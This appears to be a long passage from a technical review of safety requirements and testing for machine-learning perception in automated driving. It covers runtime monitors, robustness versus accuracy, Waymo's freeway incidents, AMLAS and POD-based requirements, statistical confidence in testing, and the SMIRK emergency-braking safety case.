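By the standard in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, a good monitor makes a system safer without making it less available. Current monitors can fall well short of this. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tested one monitor of each kind on a model that finds runways in images taken during landing. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the model had not seen in training. It counted the model's output as wrong if the model missed the runway or drew a box that was in the wrong place or too loose. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

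| Monitor | Wrong and rejected (% of all images) | Right but rejected (% of all images) | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors but also rejected 39% of the images the model had got right. The model was still wrong on more than one in six of the images that passed all three. Rejecting images at random would have left the error rate at 20.2%, and the OOD monitor did little better. It was deliberately simple, checking only brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, so a more sophisticated design may do better.

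The same OOD monitor rejected far more of the model's answers when the images were artificially corrupted. In heavy fog, it caught 96% of the model's errors but also rejected 94% of the correct answers, so in effect it was detecting fog rather than errors. This suits the landing system, whose ODD excludes fog, but in a car that must drive in fog, it would cause a hand-over on almost every foggy journey.

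By contrast, the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only 6% of the model's errors under heavy image noise, when the model was wrong on 81.6% of images. A monitor that reads the model's internal values can fail when the model does, so a requirement for sensor faults should not rely on it alone.

Missed objects are harder still, because a monitor may have nothing to examine if the detector draws no box around an object. *TRIM* (2026), which monitors lidar detectors through their internal activity over time, gives this as a reason why a model's confidence is not enough to reveal missed objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found that the standard benchmark for OOD object detection doesn't penalise a detector for ignoring unknown objects. A requirement should set the monitor's detection rate per object rather than per box. If a road has 100 unknown objects, the detector draws boxes around 60 of them,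 and the monitor flags 57 of those boxes, the detection rate is 95% per box, but the car receives a warning about only 57% of the objects.

The requirement must also define a false alarm. In *SAM3-O2D2* (2026), a second model checks whether it can find the object that the detector has reported, and the method flags the object as unfamiliar if it can't. The paper reports a "false negative" rate of 5.00%, using the term for detections on familiar data that the method wrongly flags. A safety engineer would call these false alarms. Of the 5.00 percentage points, 4.73 came from cases in which the detector itself was wrong, for example because it had reported an object where there was none. An alert in such a case is useful, so for a safety requirement it is better to count an alarm as false only when the detector was right.

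## Whether robustness needs requirements of its own

Requirements for fog, scratched lenses and missing sensors take a lot of work to write and even more to test. If models that score well on ordinary tests also did well in difficult conditions, a developer could set a demanding performance threshold and skip most of that work. Researchers have been testing this idea since 2019, mainly on photographs. Engineers who agree that the requirements must cover difficult conditions still disagree about whether to write separate requirements for them or add them to the performance requirements.

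### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a public collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as breeds of dog. For years, developers compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of dozens of existing models on 10,000 new images, ten per class, without retraining. The team followed the original procedure for collecting images as closely as they could. They took photographs from the website Flickr and paid workers to judge whether each one showed the intended class.

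Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a model from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. Much of the drop depended on how the researchers chose among the candidate images. When they kept only the images that the most workers had matched to the class, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test set, instead of about 12 points lower. A detector that scores 94% against a required 93% could therefore fail on a second test set that its testers consider equivalent.

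However, the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with roughly 1.1 extra points on the new ones, which suggested that developers could improve robustness simply by improving ordinary accuracy.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*. They plotted each model's ordinary accuracy against its accuracy under a distribution shift. After they rescaled the axes to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, the points often lay close to a straight line. This held for many model designs and training set sizes, and for shifts such as satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. It did not hold for tissue slides from a new hospital, where models with similar ordinary accuracy differed widely in accuracy under the shift. The correlation was also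 weaker for some artificial corruptions of small images.

Even if every model fell exactly on the line, a robustness requirement would still be needed, because all of the models could be too inaccurate under the shift. On the rescaled axes, a line through the two ImageNet results above predicts that a model needs about 97% accuracy on the original images to reach 93% on the new ones. A developer also has to test several models under a shift to draw its line. The line can then save some testing of later models, but only for that shift.

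Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) had used such a line as a baseline in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They defined a model's effective robustness as

effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − accuracy the line predicts.

For example, the ImageNet line predicts about 64% on the new images for a model that scores 76% on the old ones. If the model actually scores 70%, its effective robustness is 6 points. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions and found that most methods meant to make models robust gave little or no effective robustness to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception. Robustness to artificial changes often did not carry over to natural ones, which is another reason to test a detector in real fog as well as simulated fog.

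Effective robustness helps researchers compare training methods, but it is a poor basis for a safety requirement because it can favor a less accurate model. A model that scores 60% on the old images and 55% on the new ones has an effective robustness of about 8 points, higher than that of the model that scores 76% and 70%.

### The claimed trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the two goals can conflict, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed a classification task with two kinds of feature. One strong feature matches the right answer with probability p, and an attacker cannot change it enough to matter. Many weak features each say little about the answer but together almost settle it, and the attacker can shift every one of them slightly. They proved that a model with an ordinary accuracy of 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

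p / (1 − p) × δ.

If p is 0.95, a model with 99% ordinary accuracy is right at most 19% of the time under attack. A model that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. A performance requirement of 99% would therefore exclude the model that withstands the attack.

The proof applies to an artificial task in which an attacker can reverse what all the weak features indicate. The changes fog makes to an image aren't chosen to mislead the model, so the proof gives no reason to expect that training on foggy images will make a detector worse in clear weather. But Tsipras and colleagues also found that training image classifiers to resist attacks lowered their ordinary accuracy, so anyone who writes a requirement about attacks should check that a single model can meet both that requirement and the performance requirement.

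### Where the correlation breaks

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives further reason to distrust the line. It reports that the shifted test sets of common benchmarks contain subsets, sometimes more than half of a test set, in which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. The overall average had hidden this. Something similar could happen with a detector that learned that pedestrians are usually upright and on a pavement. It would score better on ordinary streets but be more likely to miss someone who had fallen in the road.

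The line can also reflect a spurious correlation. The usual check is R², the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) applied this check to models trained on tables of data and on text versions of those tables. Some of the models had collapsed, giving the same answer to every input, which could produce a spurious correlation.

Including models that don't work can inflate the correlation between performance and robustness. Suppose four detectors are right on 90%, 91%, 92% and 93% of clear images, and on 80%, 74%, 79% and 75% of foggy ones. R² is only 0.19, and the fitted line slopes downwards. Now add four collapsed detectors that report a pedestrian in every image. If half the images contain a pedestrian, these detectors score 50% in both kinds of weather, and R² rises to 0.98. This higher R² mostly reflects the gap between working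 and collapsed detectors, so it doesn't help in choosing among the working ones. Anyone who relies on such a correlation should calculate it only for models that could plausibly meet the requirement.

A high ordinary score also doesn't reveal which changes will do the most damage. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports a language model's accuracy on several tasks before and after changes to the input:

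| Ordinary accuracy | Change to the input | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | Different language | 83% |
| 98% | Rephrased template | 71% |
| 96% | Different currency format | 91% |
| 96% | Typing errors | 80% |
| 90% | Different language | 86% |
| 90% | Different worked examples | 78% |

The model scored 98% on one task and 90% on another, but after a change of language it was less accurate on the first task than on the second. Because these are different tasks, the figures don't refute a line fitted to many models' scores on one task. But nobody could have predicted the drops from the ordinary scores alone.

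The driving models that Essl and colleagues compared provide a clearer counterexample, because they all do the same task. With every sensor working, BEVFusion scored slightly higher than UniBEV, so a team choosing between them by that score would have picked BEVFusion. Without lidar, however, BEVFusion detected almost nothing, while UniBEV kept more than half of its score.

Ordinary accuracy is therefore a sensible way to shortlist models, but it can't replace testing them in each condition that alone could cause the hazard.

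### Waymo's freeway ban

The same problem can arise for a whole vehicle. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026 (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77). California nevertheless barred the cars from its freeways in November 2026.

According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions. Waymo told Paoletto (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) that the Route 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

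The two findings are compatible. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it gives no evidence about freeways. Even if it had included freeways, it would not have counted a car driving into a closure without hitting anyone as a crash. Waymo also notes that its cities have little snow and that it lacks the human mileage data needed to adjust for the time of day.

An overall crash rate can also be low despite a serious weakness. If the cars had driven 1% of their miles in a condition where they crashed ten times as often as people, and had crashed at their present rate over the rest, their overall rate would be about 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below the human rate.

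Results by city depend on what the analyst counts. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) describes an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, that found crash rates 76% below those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's analysis, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three, at 90%. Waymo's figure is for crashes with injuries, which may explain some of the difference.

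It would be a mistake to treat the freeway incidents as proof that a model wasn't robust. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described similar events from the spring. In April, cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone." These causes call for different requirements:

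| Possible cause | Where the requirement belongs |
|---|---|
| The model often misses cones and closure signs | Performance of the model |
| It misses them only in some conditions, such as at night | Robustness of the model |
| The car detects the closure but gives another hazard priority | Planning software |
| Nobody has told the car about a planned closure | Operation of the fleet |

Waymo's remedy covered several of these. It improved the recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities, slowed cars that might be in such a zone, and gave remote staff more ways to help. All the affected cars had the new software by the end of June, but the problem returned in November. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reported two further recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control. The November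 incidents may have had different causes from those in spring. A robustness requirement on the model would have prevented them only if the model had failed to recognise the closure.

### Separate claims in AMLAS

So the conditions need to be in the requirements. AMLAS puts them in separate requirements, under a robustness claim in the safety case. It doesn't defend this arrangement at length, but the arrangement has practical advantages. If a developer has tested only average performance, an assessor can see at once that the robustness claim has no evidence. The performance and robustness claims also tend to need different evidence. A test set that matches ordinary use may be enough for the performance claim, while the robustness claim needs images from every listed condition, including rare ones.

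Separate requirements can also make revision easier. AMLAS is iterative, and Paterson and colleagues expect verification to sometimes reveal conditions in which the model fails to meet a requirement. Engineers then decide whether to change the robustness requirements and collect more data. They can add a condition to these requirements without revising the argument for the performance threshold.

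### Performance requirements tied to PODs

In their July 2025 paper on camera faults, Shahbeigi and colleagues disagree with this separation, arguing that performance and robustness are "inherently coupled and should not be treated separately." They say each safety requirement should consist of a performance requirement and the partial operational domains (PODs) in which it must hold. They rewrite RQ1 for the crossing detector by adding "under all conditions defined in" a named POD. The first POD describes a camera with no faults.

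They assert the coupling more than they argue for it, but a likely reason is that neither kind of requirement can be tested alone. Testing a performance requirement such as "find 93% of pedestrians" means deciding which images to use, and a robustness requirement such as "work in fog" needs a definition of working. They say the benefits are that developers can test the model on well-defined slices of data and that each part of the safety case is easier to trace and change.

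The October 2025 lane-detection study by Shahbeigi and colleagues develops the proposal and says that it takes "a different path to AMLAS." Three of its authors, Hawkins, Paterson and Habli, also wrote AMLAS, so this looks more like a method under revision than a quarrel between rival schools. The study expresses the full set of requirements as N pairs:

{(ML-SRsᵢ, {PODⱼ, …, PODₖ})}, for i = 1 to N.

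ML-SRsᵢ is a set of performance requirements, and the PODs beside it are the conditions under which the model must meet them.

### The POD tree

The lane-detection study arranges the features of the ODD in a tree to keep track of the PODs. The main branches are scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, such as other traffic. Weather is under environmental conditions and divides into sun and rain. Engineers merge each new POD into the tree. If the first POD is a motorway in sunshine and the next is the same motorway in rain, the weather branch of the merged tree contains both sun and rain. The engineers stop adding PODs when the merged tree covers every part of the ODD that is relevant to the model.

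Engineers may leave out features that don't affect the model, but they must mark them as excluded so that a reviewer can compare the tree with the full ODD. For lane detection, Shahbeigi and colleagues would include road surface quality and perhaps exclude air temperature. The marking matters because such judgements can be wrong. For example, the same group's July paper lists extreme temperature among the faults that can affect a camera.

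Merging needs more care than the study's example suggests. Suppose the engineers start with clear weather by day, add fog by day, and then add clear weather at night. The merged tree has two kinds of weather and two kinds of light, so it appears to cover all four combinations, but the engineers haven't specified fog at night. They can catch this gap by keeping a list of the PODs and comparing it with the combinations that the tree implies.

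### One fog requirement in both forms

Suppose a detector must find at least 93% of the pedestrians at a crossing from 50 m away, and the ODD includes fog down to a visibility of 100 m. Testers get these results:

| Visibility | Share of pedestrians in the test data | Pedestrians found |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 m | 90% | 98% |
| 200–1,000 m | 8% | 95% |
| 100–200 m | 2% | 85% |

In the AMLAS form, the performance requirement sets the 93% minimum, and a robustness requirement applies it to each band of visibility. The detector finds 97.5% of pedestrians overall, so it meets the performance requirement. It fails the robustness requirement because it finds fewer than 93% in the last band.

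In the combined form, a single requirement sets the 93% and lists three PODs, one for each band. The detector meets the requirement in the first two PODs and fails in the third. The testers use the same images and get the same scores with either form. The engineers face the same choice between improving the detector and changing how the car drives in dense fog.

In the stop-sign requirements, the two forms are already close. MLR2, the robustness requirement, has no threshold of its own. Under MLR2, the mean average precision "defined in MLR1 shall be satisfied" over a table of conditions. Together, MLR1 and MLR2 amount to one performance requirement over a set of conditions, written as two sentences. The table includes the absence of rain, fog, glare and damage, so a model that meets MLR2 in every combination also reaches 0.90 in clear weather, and MLR1 adds little except the threshold. RQ2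 and RQ3 for the crossing detector borrow their thresholds in the same way. To this extent, the dispute is about how to organise the requirements.

### Different thresholds in different conditions

The forms do differ when the hazard requires a different threshold in some conditions. Suppose the car slows from 60 to 40 km/h when visibility falls below 200 m. At the braking rate that Gauerhof and colleagues assume, its braking distance drops from 25 m to 11 m. Their 50 m detection distance also allows 1.5 s for delays and a safety margin, during which the car travels 17 m at the lower speed. The detector then has to find pedestrians from 28 m away instead of 50 m.

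This also makes the task more realistic. By the usual formula for contrast in fog, a pedestrian 50 m away keeps 22% of their contrast when visibility is 100 m. At the same visibility, a pedestrian 28 m away keeps 43%, which is close to the 47% for one 50 m away when visibility is 200 m.

The combined form can handle this with two pairs, one for 50 m with the first two PODs and one for 28 m with the third. A robustness requirement worded like MLR2 applies one threshold everywhere, so the writer would have to add a second performance requirement for it to refer to.

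This flexibility is also a risk, because a developer whose model does badly in dense fog could propose a lower threshold for fog. Developers therefore need to derive each threshold separately from the hazard, for example from the stopping distance above.

### Gaps between conditions

The two forms also differ when a condition is forgotten. If nobody lists smoke from a roadside fire, for example, the general performance requirement in the AMLAS form still applies to any smoky images in the test data, although there are probably too few to affect the average. In the combined form, no requirement applies to a condition that belongs to no POD.

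The combined form does make some gaps easier to find. If one POD covers visibility over 200 m and another covers 50 to 100 m, a reviewer can see that 100 to 200 m is missing. RQ2 has no such gap because it covers "all situations" in the ODD, but that breadth is why Gauerhof and colleagues could not tell whether their detector met it.

Checking the PODs against the ODD only works if the ODD is complete. If the ODD doesn't mention smoke, the PODs can cover all of it and still omit smoke. AMLAS has the same weakness, and Paterson and colleagues require engineers to justify their list of features in the safety argument. A safety case that uses the combined form needs an equivalent justification, so it also has two claims, one that the model meets its thresholds in every POD and one that the PODs cover everything they should.

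### Faults outside the ODD

An ODD usually describes the road, the weather and the traffic, and the three main branches of the POD tree reflect this. None of them has an obvious place for equipment faults such as a scratched lens or a failed lidar, so the PODs could cover the entire ODD without including any such fault.

The July paper avoids this problem by defining the operating context to include the state of the system as well as its surroundings. The October study ties coverage to the ODD, so anyone who follows it should add a fourth branch for equipment faults. AMLAS is less likely to miss these faults because its definition of robustness doesn't depend on the ODD. Gauerhof and colleagues gave defined failures a separate requirement, RQ3.

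Some faults don't fit the combined form even with the extra branch. For a camera that has gone black, the POD should refer to the hand-over requirements instead of a performance threshold.

### Tracing a failure back to the hazard

When a model fails in one condition, engineers need to know which hazard the failure affects. A table in the lane-detection study links the limit on leaving the lane to requirements on perception, then on the ML component, then on the model. Each of the last two steps refers to a written justification. If the model's recall is too low in rain, an engineer can follow the links back to the permitted position error and ask whether a slower car could tolerate a larger error.

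The table doesn't yet have a column for PODs, so it doesn't show which conditions each requirement covers. Listing every POD could make the table very long. The grids of camera faults have 252 rows, and the lane-detection model has four performance requirements. If all four applied in every row, the engineers would have 1,008 results to track. The pairs help because one set of requirements can apply to many PODs without anyone copying out the thresholds.

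A writer can get most of the benefits of both forms from a single table. For the fog example, it might begin like this:

| Condition | Speed | Requirement | Type in AMLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility over 1,000 m | Up to 60 km/h | Find 93% of pedestrians from 50 m | Performance |
| Visibility 200–1,000 m | Up to 60 km/h | Find 93% from 50 m | Robustness |
| Visibility 100–200 m | Up to 40 km/h | Find 93% from 28 m | Robustness |
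| Light lens scratch, visibility over 200 m | Up to 60 km/h | Find 93% from 50 m | Robustness |
| No camera images | Any | Component reports the fault and the car brakes | None for the model |

Each row states a threshold and the condition in which it applies, as Shahbeigi and colleagues want. The last column lets an assessor sort the rows under the two claims that AMLAS requires. The table also makes omissions easier to spot, such as the lack of a row yet for a scratched lens when visibility is below 200 m.

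## Testing whether the requirements are met

Testers need evidence for every row of such a table, and they have to allow for chance in which images they collected. For a robustness requirement, they must also find or create the listed conditions, some of which are rare or dangerous on real roads.

### Allowing for luck

Suppose a detector must find at least 93% of pedestrians, and it finds 940 of the 1,000 in the test data. That 94% is above the threshold, but a detector with a true rate just under 93% could score the same if the test images happened to be easy. Testers can account for this with a confidence bound, the lowest true rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. At 95% confidence, the bound here is about 92.6%, so the test does not yet show that the detector meets the requirement. If it found 1,880 of 2,000 pedestrians, also 94%, the bound would be just over 93% and the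 detector would pass.

The bound accounts only for chance. Herd and Burton (2024) point out in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* that the failure rate on test data only approximates the rate in operation. The difference between the two rates also depends on how well the data represent the model's inputs and how well the engineers have understood the task.

### The zero-failure rule

The arithmetic is simplest when the model makes no mistakes in the test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of n independent samples without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, testers need enough samples to bring this chance down to 5%:

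(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a miss rate p of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so testers need 299 samples. When p is small, 3/p is a good approximation, and it also works for failures per hour.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Evidence needed, without a single failure |
|---|---|
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 samples |
| Miss rate below 1% in each of the 1,728 combinations in the stop-sign table | 516,672 samples |
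| Fewer than 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, the lane-detection budget | About 640 million hours |

The last figure is about 73,000 years of driving. A fleet of 10,000 cars running day and night would need more than seven years to drive that long, and updating the model would generally mean starting again. Engineers therefore have to derive model thresholds that they can test, such as a minimum recall. The claim about failures per hour then depends on that derivation as much as on the test.

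A zero-failure test also often fails good models. A detector that misses 1 sign in 1,000 is ten times better than required, yet it has a 26% chance of missing at least one of 299. Over 1,728 conditions, it would fail in about 447. Testers can reduce these failures by allowing a few misses in a larger sample. One miss in 473 samples, or two in 628, also shows a miss rate below 1%. They have to choose the sample size in advance, because testers who keep adding images until the model passes will eventually pass some bad models.

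### Correlated frames

These figures assume independent samples. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 299 frames in 10 s, and all of them may show the same pedestrian. A standard correction from survey statistics estimates how many independent samples n frames are worth:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of frames of each pedestrian and ρ is the correlation between errors in those frames. With 30 frames of each pedestrian, a test worth 299 independent samples needs roughly:

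| Correlation between frames | Frames | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 299 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4,635 | 155 |
| 1 (all right or all wrong) | 8,970 | 299 |

If the errors are fully correlated, a test of all 1,728 conditions would need 15.5 million frames. Testers seldom know the correlation in advance, so it is safer to count each pedestrian, rather than each frame, as one sample. Even different pedestrians may not be independent if they all crossed the same street on the same afternoon. Driving hours have the same problem. If 1,000 cars pass the same faded lane markings in one morning, they provide closer to one test of those markings than 1,000.

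### Four kinds of robustness test

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Slices of real data | How often the model fails in a real condition | How it does in conditions with few images, or whether the condition itself caused the failures |
| Synthetic corruption | How much an artificial change lowers the score on the same images | How the model does in the real condition |
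| Simulation | What the whole system does, even in dangerous scenarios | That real roads look and behave like simulated ones |
| Formal verification | That no change within a defined set can alter the answer for a given image | Anything about other images or other changes |

Slices of real data give the most direct evidence, and they can reveal problems nobody expected, such as the wildfire model's failures in urban areas. Their main weakness is that data for rare conditions is scarce.

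Testers can use synthetic corruption to make as many foggy images as they like, and they know that the fog caused any drop in the score. But they can't tell from the scores how many pedestrians the model would miss on a foggy road, because robustness to artificial changes often doesn't carry over to natural ones.

Simulation has a similar problem. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports on a German project to build a safety case for a driverless regional train, which has to detect obstacles on the track. The project found suitable tests for many known weaknesses of ML, but it could not show that it had dealt with the gap between synthetic and real data. Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that had. The project also could not show that the model was reliable in corner cases, which would first require a method for finding them.

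### Formal verification

Formal verification proves that a model meets a requirement for every input in a defined set, even an infinite one, instead of testing a sample. For example, suppose a toy detector looks at two pixels, with brightness a and b between 0 and 1, and reports a pedestrian if 2a − b is more than 1. For an image with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the score is 1.2. If each pixel may change by up to 0.05, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.75 − 0.45 = 1.05, so the detector reports the pedestrian under every such change. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 0.9, so the detector can miss the pedestrian.

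A verifier can track the lowest and highest possible values through each layer of a real network in the same way. But in a large network, these bounds may combine extremes that can't occur together. They grow looser with each layer, so the verifier may fail to prove a property that is true. *VerifIoU* applies this kind of bound to the overlap between a predicted box and the correct one.

Engineers learn little about how a model handles weather by verifying it against small pixel changes, because fog that leaves a pedestrian 47% of their contrast can change pixels by far more than 0.05. They can instead describe the fog with a formula whose only variable is density, and try to prove that the model's answer holds over the whole range of densities. The proof then covers only fog that fits the formula, on the images they checked.

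*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) discusses proving robustness with a probability of 1 − ε instead of certainty, and describes this weaker guarantee as appropriate for some properties. If a model makes no errors on 299 randomly chosen changes to an image, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such changes cause an error. This doesn't help against an attacker, who would look for the changes that cause errors.

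### The SMIRK emergency brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case, published with its software and data. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a simulated car. When the radar reports an object that the car would hit within 4 s, an ML model checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a "safety cage" runs out-of-distribution detection on the object and applies simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground. The car brakes only if the object passes these checks. The cage is meant to prevent "ghost braking" for harmless objects, which a driver would have no chance to counteract.

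The team adapted most of the requirements from the crossing detector. Engineers who had not helped develop the model then tested it on 208,884 new images. The last performance result below comes from separate tests of the whole system.

| Performance requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93% | 96.1% for the model alone, 94.4% with the cage |
| 2. Miss rate of at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% alone, 3.2% with the cage |
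| 3. At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | 0.21% alone, 0.015% with the cage |
| 4. In 99% of runs of five images, miss no pedestrian within 80 m more than once | 99.87% of runs alone, 97.7% with the cage |
| 5. Place pedestrians within 80 m to within 50 cm | Largest error 12.8 cm |
| 6. Process at least 10 images a second | Slowest image took 51.6 ms, or about 19 a second |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but with the cage it doesn't meet the fourth as written. That requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of runs. The test used a limit of 3%, and SMIRK had more than one miss in 2.3% of runs. Either the requirement or the test contains the wrong number, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

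The first requirement has a different problem. Accuracy normally includes true negatives, but nobody can count the places in an image where a detector correctly draws no box. The testers instead divided the number of correct detections by the number of all images, including those without a pedestrian. If they had counted only images with a pedestrian, the result with the cage would have been 98.0%. The error had little effect here because few images had no pedestrian. If half had none, a perfect detector would have scored 50% and failed the requirement.

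### SMIRK's robustness requirements

The four robustness requirements apply to pedestrians within 50 m. The testers checked them mainly by testing the model on slices of the data, but most slices include pedestrians at all distances. The shares below are for the model with the cage.

| Robustness requirement | Share of pedestrians found |
|---|---|
| 1. Perform as required in all situations within the ODD | No figure of its own |
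| 2. Identify pedestrians in any upright pose | 96.7% when running, 96.5% when walking |
| 3. Identify pedestrians of any size | 99.4% of children within 80 m |
| 4. Identify pedestrians of any appearance | 96.2% for the man, 99.9% for the woman, 93.6% for the child |

The child's lower figure comes almost entirely from distances over 80 m, which Borg and colleagues treat as outside the ODD.

SMIRK's ODD is very narrow, which makes the first requirement less demanding than it sounds. The ODD consists of rural roads in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, clean sensors, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, so robustness mainly means handling variation in the pedestrian's pose, size and appearance. SMIRK's developers kept the ODD narrow to make a complete safety case feasible. The case is still large, but it provides no evidence about conditions such as fog, rain, darkness and a dirty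 lens, which take up most of a robustness table for a real car.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of values so that every pair of values was covered. SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, so braking barely slowed the car. SMIRK never braked in 13 more scenarios where the obstacle was a simple shape such as a cone. Even if the pedestrian scenarios were a random sample of real encounters, 25 successes out of 25 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11% by the zero-failure rule.

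### A failure hidden by the average

Without the safety cage, SMIRK would fail the third performance requirement. The cage reduces false positives within 80 m from 330 to 23. It also increases the number of images in which SMIRK misses a pedestrian within 80 m, from 210 to 2,972.

Nearly all the extra misses involve a male construction worker, one of only three figures in the test data. The other two are a woman in business clothes and a child. The cage raises the misses for the construction worker from 54 to 2,600, but for the woman only from 74 to 87. The development data had no construction workers, so the cage presumably rejects him because of his clothes.

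All the extra misses occur within 50 m, where the miss rate must not exceed 7%. The paper doesn't give a separate miss rate for the construction worker at that distance. But the three pedestrian figures appear in almost equal numbers of images, so he should be in about 29,000 of the 87,012 pedestrian images within 50 m. SMIRK would then miss him in about 9% of them, which isn't visible in the overall rate of 3.2%. If the second performance requirement has to hold regardless of a pedestrian's appearance, as the fourth robustness requirement implies, SMIRK doesn't meet it.

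Borg and colleagues examined the child's results closely because they considered that slice the most troublesome, but did not do the same for the construction worker. The 9% figure could understate the consequences on the road, because once the cage has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it in later images.

The case also shows that a large number of images can provide little evidence. The 208,884 images come from fewer than 1,900 simulated scenarios, and only one figure wears work clothes, so the sample size for judging whether SMIRK recognises construction workers is one.

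### Estimating performance by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that makes such gaps harder to overlook. Engineers divide the ODD into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keep a separate count of successes r and failures s for each one. The usual settings give:

expected success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no data, the expected rate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. As results accumulate, the expected rate approaches the measured rate and the uncertainty shrinks. If the car can't identify the situation with certainty, it divides each result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if there is an 80% probability that a failure happened in rain and a 20% probability that it happened in dry weather, the failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.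 The method then combines the estimates for each situation into an overall estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

Herd and colleagues tried it on a detector and a large public set of driving images. For people, the results included:

| Situation | People in the images | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 24,650 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
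| Rain, night | 375 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found only 5 of 22 people. Herd and colleagues treat these conditions as needing more testing or a restriction on use. The case for a restriction is already strong. If the 22 results are independent, the true recall is very probably between 10% and 44%, so more data are unlikely to bring it anywhere near 93%. More testing would be worthwhile mainly if the 22 people came from a few images.

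Herd and colleagues acknowledge most of the method's limits. It assumes that results within a situation are independent and equally likely to be failures, so it would miss a weakness such as dark clothing at night unless clothing were one of the dimensions. It counts a distant pedestrian the same as a nearby one. Each new dimension multiplies the number of situations and leaves less data for each. The method also leaves out any condition that nobody listed, so a division by weather and lighting would not have found SMIRK's problem with the construction worker.

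### Doubts about the evidence itself

Other methods adjust a score for doubts about the test. In *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) note that it is often unclear how a metric relates to a safety requirement, how to choose its target value, and how much confidence the result justifies. They use subjective logic, the system behind the formulas above, to describe both the model's properties and the evidence for them. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1.

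Herd and Burton use this system to discount a test result according to how much they trust the evidence behind it. Suppose a detector finds all 299 pedestrians in a test. The belief that it will find the next one is 299/301, or 0.993. If the engineers' belief that the test data represent real traffic is only 0.9, the combined belief is 0.9 × 0.993 = 0.894, and the remaining 0.106 is uncertainty. More images from the same source could not raise the combined belief above 0.9. To exceed that limit, the engineers would need better evidence that the data represent real traffic.

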